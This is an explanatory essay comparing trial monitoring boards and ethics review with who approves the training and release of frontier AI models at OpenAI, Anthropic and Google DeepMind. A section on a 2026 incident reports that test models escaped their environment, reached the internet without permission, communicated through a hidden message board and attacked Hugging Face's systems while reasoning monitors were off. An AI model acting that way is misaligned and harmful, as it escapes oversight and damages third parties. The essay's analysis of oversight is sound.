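The board saw its first results in September 1988, with the two groups labelled only X and Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. Members decided not to find out which group was taking the drugs, and planned to meet again in six months. The 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected, and the trial was meant to study long-term use.

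The trial's coordinating centre kept counting deaths every month, and in late January it warned the sponsor, a US government institute, that the gap had grown. The board learned on 2 March that the extra deaths were among patients taking the drugs. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search for unreported deaths, then met in mid-April and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of 730 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebos, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The board told the sponsor the same day, and drug regulators in the three countries involved heard soon afterwards.

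In hindsight, the September results had already crossed the boundary for harm, with 19 deaths among patients on the drugs and 3 in the other group. But staff later found deaths that clinics had not yet reported, which changed the September counts to 22 and 10, a difference too small to cross the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the evidence would have weakened soon afterwards, and doctors who believed in the drugs might have kept prescribing them. Still, if members had known that the 19 deaths were among patients on the drugs, they might have asked for a fuller count immediately instead of waiting months.

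An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have been too strict to stop the trial in April. Based on the board's revised estimate of 300 sudden deaths, it would have required a gap of about 35 deaths. The gap for encainide and flecainide was then 24 (33 against 9). CAST used a more flexible method that was easier to trigger early.

The board let the moricizine part continue because there were few deaths and the drug seemed slightly better than the placebo. It also had the trial redesigned so that some patients took a placebo during the first two weeks, instead of everyone taking a drug. Fifteen patients on moricizine had died suddenly in those two weeks by July 1991, compared with three on the placebo, and the board recommended ending that part too.

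A justified stop can also lead to excessive caution elsewhere. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors extended it to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST did not study.

### AstraZeneca and its US board

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial. The trial included 32,449 adults in the United States, Chile and Peru, according to Global Autoimmune Institute's *NIH Releases Statement Regarding AstraZeneca Vaccine* (2021). Late that day, the trial's monitoring board told the company and two US agencies that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the complaint public within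 hours.

In its letter, the board put the vaccine's efficacy at between 69% and 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a planned interim analysis and promised to share newer data with the board, according to Advisory Board's *NIAID* (2021). Later that week, the company published an updated figure of 76%.

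The board was right that the newer data were less favourable, although 76% was above the board's own range and only three points below the company's first figure. The public dispute may have damaged confidence in a vaccine that worked well. But the company had chosen to publicise an old number when it could have used a newer one, at a time when people were deciding whether to trust the vaccine.

The board had no authority over the announcement and was not asking anyone to stop the trial. It got a correction within days because it could complain to a government agency that was willing to publish the complaint. If it had reported only to AstraZeneca, the company could have kept the disagreement private.

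### Trials that stop too early

Ending a trial early for benefit gives more people a good treatment sooner, but it also tends to exaggerate how good the treatment is. In the table above, a trial can stop after 100 deaths only if the drug appears to prevent at least 63% of deaths. A drug that really prevents 20% would reach that threshold only through a very unlikely chance result, which would inflate the reported effect.

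Clinical trials that stop early for benefit often do so on little evidence. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* describes a review of 143 such trials by Montori and colleagues. Half of the trials had recorded no more than 66 of the events they were counting, such as deaths or heart attacks, and the typical trial reported that the treatment cut the risk by 47%.

Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that were not stopped early. The relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials. If a drug cut deaths by 20% in the full-length trials, a relative risk of 0.8, the relative risk in the stopped trials would typically be about 0.57, a cut of 43%. Having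 a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to this exaggeration, but it was much smaller in trials with at least 500 events.

This comparison probably overstates the problem. Trials with lucky early results stop, so those that run to the end are disproportionately unlucky and may understate the benefit. In that case, the true effect is somewhere between the estimates from the two groups. Even so, a board should be slow to stop a trial for benefit when few events have occurred. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that researchers disclose who decided to stop and the funder's role in the decision, which helps readers judge how much to trust the result.

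### Different answers to the same study

Ethics boards can disagree about the same study even when they apply the same rules. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) followed the approval of one low-risk study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study was designed to qualify for a quick review, but 31 clinics' boards required a full review. Ten gave it a quick review, one exempted it from review and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on approvals over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic.

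Some of these differences may reflect local conditions, but when some boards exempt a study and others refuse it, they cannot all have judged its risk correctly. The burden of review is easier to justify for a trial of a new drug than for a study that only observes ordinary care.

HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up early research, states that ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can delay the first patient's enrolment in a drug trial by up to 13 months. HHS does not say how much of this delay is due to ethics boards, and it wants to make trials faster, so 13 months is best read as an upper limit on the delay the boards cause.

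A dispute over a project to reduce infections in Michigan hospitals shows how review can obstruct work that carries almost no risk. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Michigan hospitals introduced a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, with steps such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with an antiseptic. In participating intensive care units, the median rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

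The university's ethics board had decided that the project did not need a full review. In 2007, after a complaint, the federal office that oversees research disagreed because the team was collecting data to learn whether the checklist worked, and the researchers stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, the office announced in February 2008 that the hospitals could continue, since they were now using the checklist as ordinary care. The hospitals would not have needed any review to use the checklist without measuring its results, although the risk to patients would have been the same.

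### Deaths in research

Ethics review became stricter because researchers had harmed people. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. At least 28 died of the disease. In 1974, Congress made ethics review a condition of federal funding for research on people.

People later died in studies that ethics boards had approved. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The government then set up a new office to oversee research and tightened the monitoring of gene therapy trials. In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. Neither the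 researchers nor the ethics board had found old reports that the chemical could damage the lungs. Investigators found that the board did not discuss most studies individually at its meetings.

The syphilis study is strong evidence that researchers should not be the only judges of their own work. The deaths of Gelsinger and Roche are evidence that a board's approval does not protect participants if the board lacks the facts or barely discusses the study.

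It is much harder to show how many deaths review prevents. Suppose it halved the number of deaths that research causes, from 2 to 1 per 10,000 participants. An experiment would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one group would have to join unreviewed studies. Records of refusals do not help much either, because boards often make a study safer by requiring changes, and some researchers drop risky plans that they expect a board to refuse. The people who would have benefited from a delayed treatment are equally hard to count, so any claim about whether review does more harm than good rests mostly on judgement.

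### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's 2024 draft guidance on monitoring boards would replace its 2006 guidance but is not yet in effect (Advarra, *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*). The draft reflects the spread of boards to smaller trials and the use of one board to oversee several trials of the same product. NIH (2026) is also preparing to replace its 1998 monitoring policy, and held a public webinar about this in May 2026. SPIRIT 2025 defines a board as independent if its members have no part in running the trial and nobody involved in the trial can unfairly influence them.

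The larger change would extend single-board ethics review of multi-site studies to research the FDA regulates, including company-funded drug trials. NIH policy and the federal rules for government-funded research already require a single ethics board for most US studies that take place at several institutions. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed the extension, and in June 2026 HHS described the FDA as still considering such a rule. Formal rulemaking can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

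Single review saves paperwork, and it can also stop more dangerous studies. When 20 hospitals each use their own board, each board can veto the study only at its own hospital, so a refusal at one does not prevent the study at the other 19. Suppose each board wrongly approves 10% of dangerous studies, independently of the others. A dangerous study would then go ahead at one or more hospitals 88% of the time, as in the unilateralist's curse, compared with 10% if one board decided for all of them.

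However, when a single board makes a mistake, patients at all 20 hospitals are exposed to it. On average, two hospitals run the dangerous study under either system, but separate boards limit the worst case and give local doctors more chances to notice a problem. Those chances help little unless a board that refuses a study tells the others why.

Single review also affects who chooses the board. Riddle, in *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*, expects sponsors of company-funded trials to have the final say, and describes this as shifting power away from hospitals. Riddle works for Advarra, which sells ethics reviews. A sponsor that can switch to a more agreeable board has some of the influence that polluting plants in Gujarat had over the auditors they hired. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning boards to trials, or by making sponsors disclose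 earlier refusals.

### What these vetoes depend on

An ethics board's veto is strong because the institution's leaders cannot approve what the board has refused, and because the government can withhold research money from an institution that ignores this rule. A company could adopt the same rule as its own policy, but its leaders could later change it unless an outside body enforced it.

Monitoring boards show that advisers can have nearly as much influence as keyholders when they see the evidence first, commit to stopping criteria before the results arrive, and can count on a regulator or an ethics board hearing about their warnings. CAST's board met all three conditions. A sponsor that set up a board but kept the data to itself would get very little protection from it.

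The nature of clinical trials also helps data safety monitoring boards. Any single death in CAST could have been due to heart disease, but comparison with a placebo group let the board see that the drugs were killing people. Harm in a trial also usually builds up patient by patient, so stopping early prevents most of it. CAST ended its test of encainide and flecainide after only about 15% of the expected deaths. A drug company can also run a trial properly without knowing which group is doing better, so it can leave the results to outsiders. AI developers use test results to decide how to train a model further, so they could not stay blind to them in the same way.

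## Who must agree before a frontier AI model is trained or released

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, largely write their own approval rules and can change them, whereas an ethics board's veto over medical research rests on federal rules. A developer first trains and tests a model, then usually lets its own staff use it, then releases it to the public. If a rule covers only the release, the people running the project can make all the earlier decisions alone.

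### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI has based its release decisions on its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two levels of dangerous capability. The company does not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

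At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The group therefore only advises, and release requires only management's approval.

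In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework applies to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases. OpenAI (2026) says its older policy is still the foundation of its approach.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to the public, notes that California can penalise the company for breaking the newer policy. That policy leaves out the promise to stop developing a model further at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both therefore depend more on OpenAI's willingness to keep its word.

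### A committee that can halt a release

At OpenAI, the second key belongs to a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object in return for a list of promises. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and has a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

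The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. When making decisions about safety, its members and the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits.

Because the committee can go beyond the thresholds, its task is a merit review. If members could only check that staff had applied the thresholds correctly, they would have to let through a model with a danger that nobody had thought to set a threshold for.

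It is less clear whether the approval right means that every release must wait for the committee's agreement, or only that the committee can step in when it objects. Not For Private Gain also criticizes OpenAI for not publishing the contract or explaining which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, members asked for more information before their final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company. His mention of a final review suggests that releases normally wait for the committee.

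This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. The informal requests may matter as much as the formal ones, since Rosenbacke and colleagues give more weight to decisions that changed after a challenge than to the number of stops. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or how many it approved without delay. The absence of pushback would also mean more if the committee had tried to block a profitable release, because a company can tolerate a short delay fairly easily.

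### How independent the committee is

In criticisms published in September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. So if the company's directors wanted to release a model, nearly the same people would decide whether the nonprofit should stop it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had recently joined both boards, also ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

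The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each. Training can remind them of those duties, but it doesn't change what they stand to gain. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals, but thinks directors on both boards will be dazzled by the potential profits.

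The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff, although the nonprofit had hired people to give out grants. Without staff, members have to rely on the company for most of their facts, much as NASA's senior managers relied on Marshall before the Challenger launch. The nonprofit could probably fix this, because the memorandum requires the company to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and gives the nonprofit's board the last word on what is reasonable.

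OpenAI has since acted on one of the complaints. The memorandum gave it a year to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter cannot outvote the other directors, but they can hear what the company's board hears and object without being responsible for the company's profits.

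Formal powers may also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so it did not test a safety veto, but directors who consider blocking an important release will still know what happened to their predecessors.

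### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Every decision that led to the attack came before anyone had to decide on a release. Not For Private Gain has pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures:

| When | What the models did | What people at OpenAI decided |
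|---|---|---|
| May | Reached the internet without permission, and used an improvised message board to communicate between test environments | A team noticed the messages but did not understand their significance |
| 27 June | Continued the suspicious activity | Responders linked it to an evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 4 July | Crashed an internal server | Staff patched the server and resumed tests of hacking ability on 7 July |
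| Later in July | Attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 separate actions | Staff took a week to realise that OpenAI's models were responsible |

About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests.

Two employees had warned top executives about weak security months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. So the planned release date was influencing safety decisions long before the release came up for approval.

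The public does not know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. The memorandum covers developing models as well as deploying them, so the committee probably had the authority to stop the tests. But the restart on 7 July came only ten days after the responders' decision on 27 June, so a part-time committee could have intervened only if somebody told it quickly. A company could require staff to report certain events to the committee at once, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. The committee would then learn of such an event even if nobody had yet recognised how serious it was.

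After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the pause lasted two weeks for the latest models intended for release and longer for the largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The *Preparedness Framework* did not specify safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model got there. OpenAI had not made that update when it classed Astra as Critical, so Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising its safeguards. Medical monitoring boards agree on their stopping rules before they see results, partly to avoid this situation.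 In August, OpenAI promised to update the policy and slow its training in the meantime.

### Vetoes over training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for approving frontier training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexities that are hard to foresee.

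*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the approval process. The safety case has to explain how the training discourages bad behaviour, how securely the model is contained, and how staff monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team must respond. The case next goes to a group of senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run. The group includes the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist.

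This is a proceed-by-all rule for a merit review, and the dissenting report may add more to it than another veto would. Suppose the safety case omits 10% of serious flaws, so that no reader can notice them, and each of three leaders independently misses 20% of the rest. All three would miss 10.7% of serious flaws. A fourth leader would reduce that only to 10.1%. A dissenting report that uncovered half of the omitted flaws, so that the three leaders could judge them, would reduce it to 5.8%.

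Under the guidelines, a training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a fixed time. A dangerous run can therefore no longer continue just because an employee is absent or overworked. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a false alarm mostly leaves computers idle.

An automatic pause does not help if someone answers the alert and makes the wrong decision. In June, OpenAI's responders looked at the suspicious activity and decided the evaluation could continue. A separate rule in the guidelines partly covers this case. It calls for a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case, but someone still has to recognise that the problem is serious enough.

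Under OpenAI's guidelines, the Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. The leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and performance reviews take safety into account. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to change them.

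The main weakness is that the people with vetoes all work under the same chief executive. OpenAI's reorganisation may have made this worse. In July 2026, the company put safety and research under one new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). If the head of safety now reports to someone also responsible for producing better models, that veto is less independent than the job title suggests.

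The dissenting report also needs an author who is not afraid to write it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the Safety and Security Committee that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The reasons for the dismissal are disputed, and the three deny that they were the source of a leak to the press. Even if the company had good grounds, an employee asked to criticise a major training run may well think of the dismissal before writing anything blunt.

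### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide on plans to develop and deploy models. Their decision centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026. Experts at the company draft the report, other employees look for weaknesses in it, and the two decision-makers then read the draft and the criticism.

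Once the two keyholders have approved a report, they must send it, their decision and the internal criticism to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission. An employee's objection therefore reaches people above the keyholders, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections to the Challenger launch. But the Board and the Trust receive it after the decision, when it is harder to change course.

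The joint approval applies to a periodic report, not to each new model. A report covers models already public on a chosen date, so Anthropic can release a model between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

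The rule is looser for models that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company concludes that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model may be in use inside the company throughout that time. Some review takes place before internal deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it. The report also includes Claude's review of its main safety argument, but Claude is at most an adviser here and may share the blind spots of the models being assessed.

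The chief executive presumably outranks the other keyholder, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy describes as a designated member of staff. The policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, and it sets no fixed term. It protects employees from retaliation for reporting a breach of the policy, but refusing to approve a risk report is not reporting a breach, so an officer who refuses might not be protected.

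### When the Board and the Trust must also agree

Anthropic's policy requires two more approvals when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, in which the company argues that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the Board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

A good reason to be stricter about this argument is that every company in a race can use it at the same time. Suppose five developers each create a fifth of the total risk. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave 80% of the risk in place, so all five continue, although they could remove the whole risk by stopping together.

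The extra approvals are required only if someone decides that the comparison plays a "major role". The policy does not assign that decision to the Board or the Trust, and it has the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls about interpreting the rules. The first two keyholders may therefore decide whether the Board and the Trust must also approve. The Board and the Trust see every report afterwards and could object to how the first two classified it.

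The Trust is the stronger of the two bodies. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes, according to Stokel-Walker. The Trust also chooses its own new members. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

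Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which could increase the commercial pressure on its directors. Trustees who own no shares help offset that pressure. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is something of a gamble on the trustees' character, and that the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier also found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the Board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

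The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. These changes can be large. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that condition with a judgement about whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

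Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but a fixed condition would have bound the keyholders even under pressure, whereas weighing risks and benefits gives them room to talk themselves into a release. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors have strong safety measures.

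The policy also sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a company can meet by doubling the pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. Meeting it commits Anthropic to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and, in some cases, outside review of its reports. It does not add a keyholder, so the same two people can keep approving reports unless the comparison with competitors becomes important.

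### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is less specific about who must agree. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes its rule for models that reach an "alert threshold", a warning level for dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, the company's response plan needs approval from governance bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

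The wording doesn't make clear whether one council's approval is enough or all three must agree. If one is enough and the company can choose which, it could pick the most lenient. The councils approve a response plan, which is not quite the same as approving a release.

### A joint board that one company bypassed

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of powerful models by either company. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a small number of users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the test public in 2024. Microsoft first denied his account, then confirmed that it had run the test without the board's prior review and said that the board approved it later.

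Microsoft could act before the board agreed because it already had the model and controlled the search engine. A Minuteman officer, by contrast, cannot launch a missile until someone turns the second key. An AI company could make its approvals harder to bypass by adding an execution check, in which the systems that serve a model to users will not run it until every keyholder has signed electronically. Two-party access to model weights already works similarly. The company would have to apply the check to small tests too, because a trial on a few users can easily seem too minor to need approval.

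### How the arrangements compare

The table sets out the public rules. The last column includes delays and pauses, since outright refusals are hard to find.

| Arrangement | Keyholders | Who can remove them | Stage covered | Default | Recorded refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's management | Chief executive or a delegate | The company's board | Internal use and release; development too at the Critical level | No release at the High level without sufficient safeguards | Pause in some training, August 2026 |
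| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee, alongside management | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Development and release | Unclear if the committee does not answer | Two formal requests for delay |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Senior leaders in research and safety, and the chief scientist | Presumably the chief executive | Training | No run without approval; pause if nobody answers an alert | None publicly known |
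| Anthropic's usual rule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Board for the chief executive; not specified for the officer | All three stages, mainly through periodic reports | Not specified if the two disagree | None publicly known |
| Anthropic's rule when competitors' risks are central | The same two, the Board and the Trust | The Trust for four directors, shareholders for three; trustees choose new trustees | The same | No approval of the report unless all agree | None publicly known |
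| Google DeepMind | One or more councils | Not specified in the approval rule | Response to an alert threshold | Not specified in the approval rule | None publicly known |

If no refusals are on record, keyholders may be approving everything, teams may be fixing problems before asking for approval, or companies may be keeping refusals private. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart if developers published how many proposals each keyholder reviewed, delayed and changed. Only OpenAI's committee has disclosed any of these figures, and it did so because its chair had to testify in court.

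Which stages an approval process covers can matter more than how strict it is. Suppose 20% of serious harm begins during training and tests, 30% during internal use, and 50% after release. A process that caught 60% of problems at every stage would prevent more harm than a release committee that never made a mistake, because the committee could prevent only the 50% that begins after release. The actual shares are unknown, but the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released.

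Internal use has the least specific rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal models, and Anthropic reviews models before its staff use them. But neither company publicly requires a named group to agree each time it gives an internal model new powers, such as access to the internet or the ability to change the company's own code. These decisions are much more frequent than releases, so sending them all to a board committee would slow the work badly. A company could let two trained employees approve routine access and have senior leaders review only powers that no earlier model has had.

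## The case for and against an approval from outside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside researchers work inside the company and assess its models. These embedded evaluators see far more than earlier outside testers did, but none of the published terms lets them refuse a release. Governments do not routinely approve releases either, though some can stop a model they consider dangerous.

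### What embedded evaluators can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has six researchers at Anthropic. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

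Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish what it finds.

Even publishing a review has limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that evidence could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR published that doubt in November, nearly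 four months later. A keyholder with the same doubt could have withheld approval until Anthropic resolved it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Apollo Research has a team of six investigating for four months whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December.

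OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and they can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In September, Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and Mowshowitz considers the promise unmet, though he is glad the assessments are happening.

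Under Transluce's terms, its complete findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release but has had to rely on OpenAI for most of its facts. This could make the committee a stronger check on releases.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but they don't fix the last problem. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work there has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

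### What governments can stop

Mid-2026 accounts of the US government's power seem to conflict, partly because the policy changed. The Next Web reported that an early draft of an executive order would have made 90 days of testing mandatory. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that the National Security Agency runs classified tests under the scheme.

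Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped a model anyway, issuing an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that in effect suspended access worldwide. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, in Sexton's view, but faced no such order.

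A US developer does not need the government's approval to release a model, but the government can halt one afterwards, and in this case it did so without showing the public what standard it applied. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

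State laws mostly require disclosure. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three requires an official's approval before a model is released. The EU's AI Act doesn't either, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can later demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing.

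### Proposals for an outside key

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes US legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait.

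Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would also let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a deployment.

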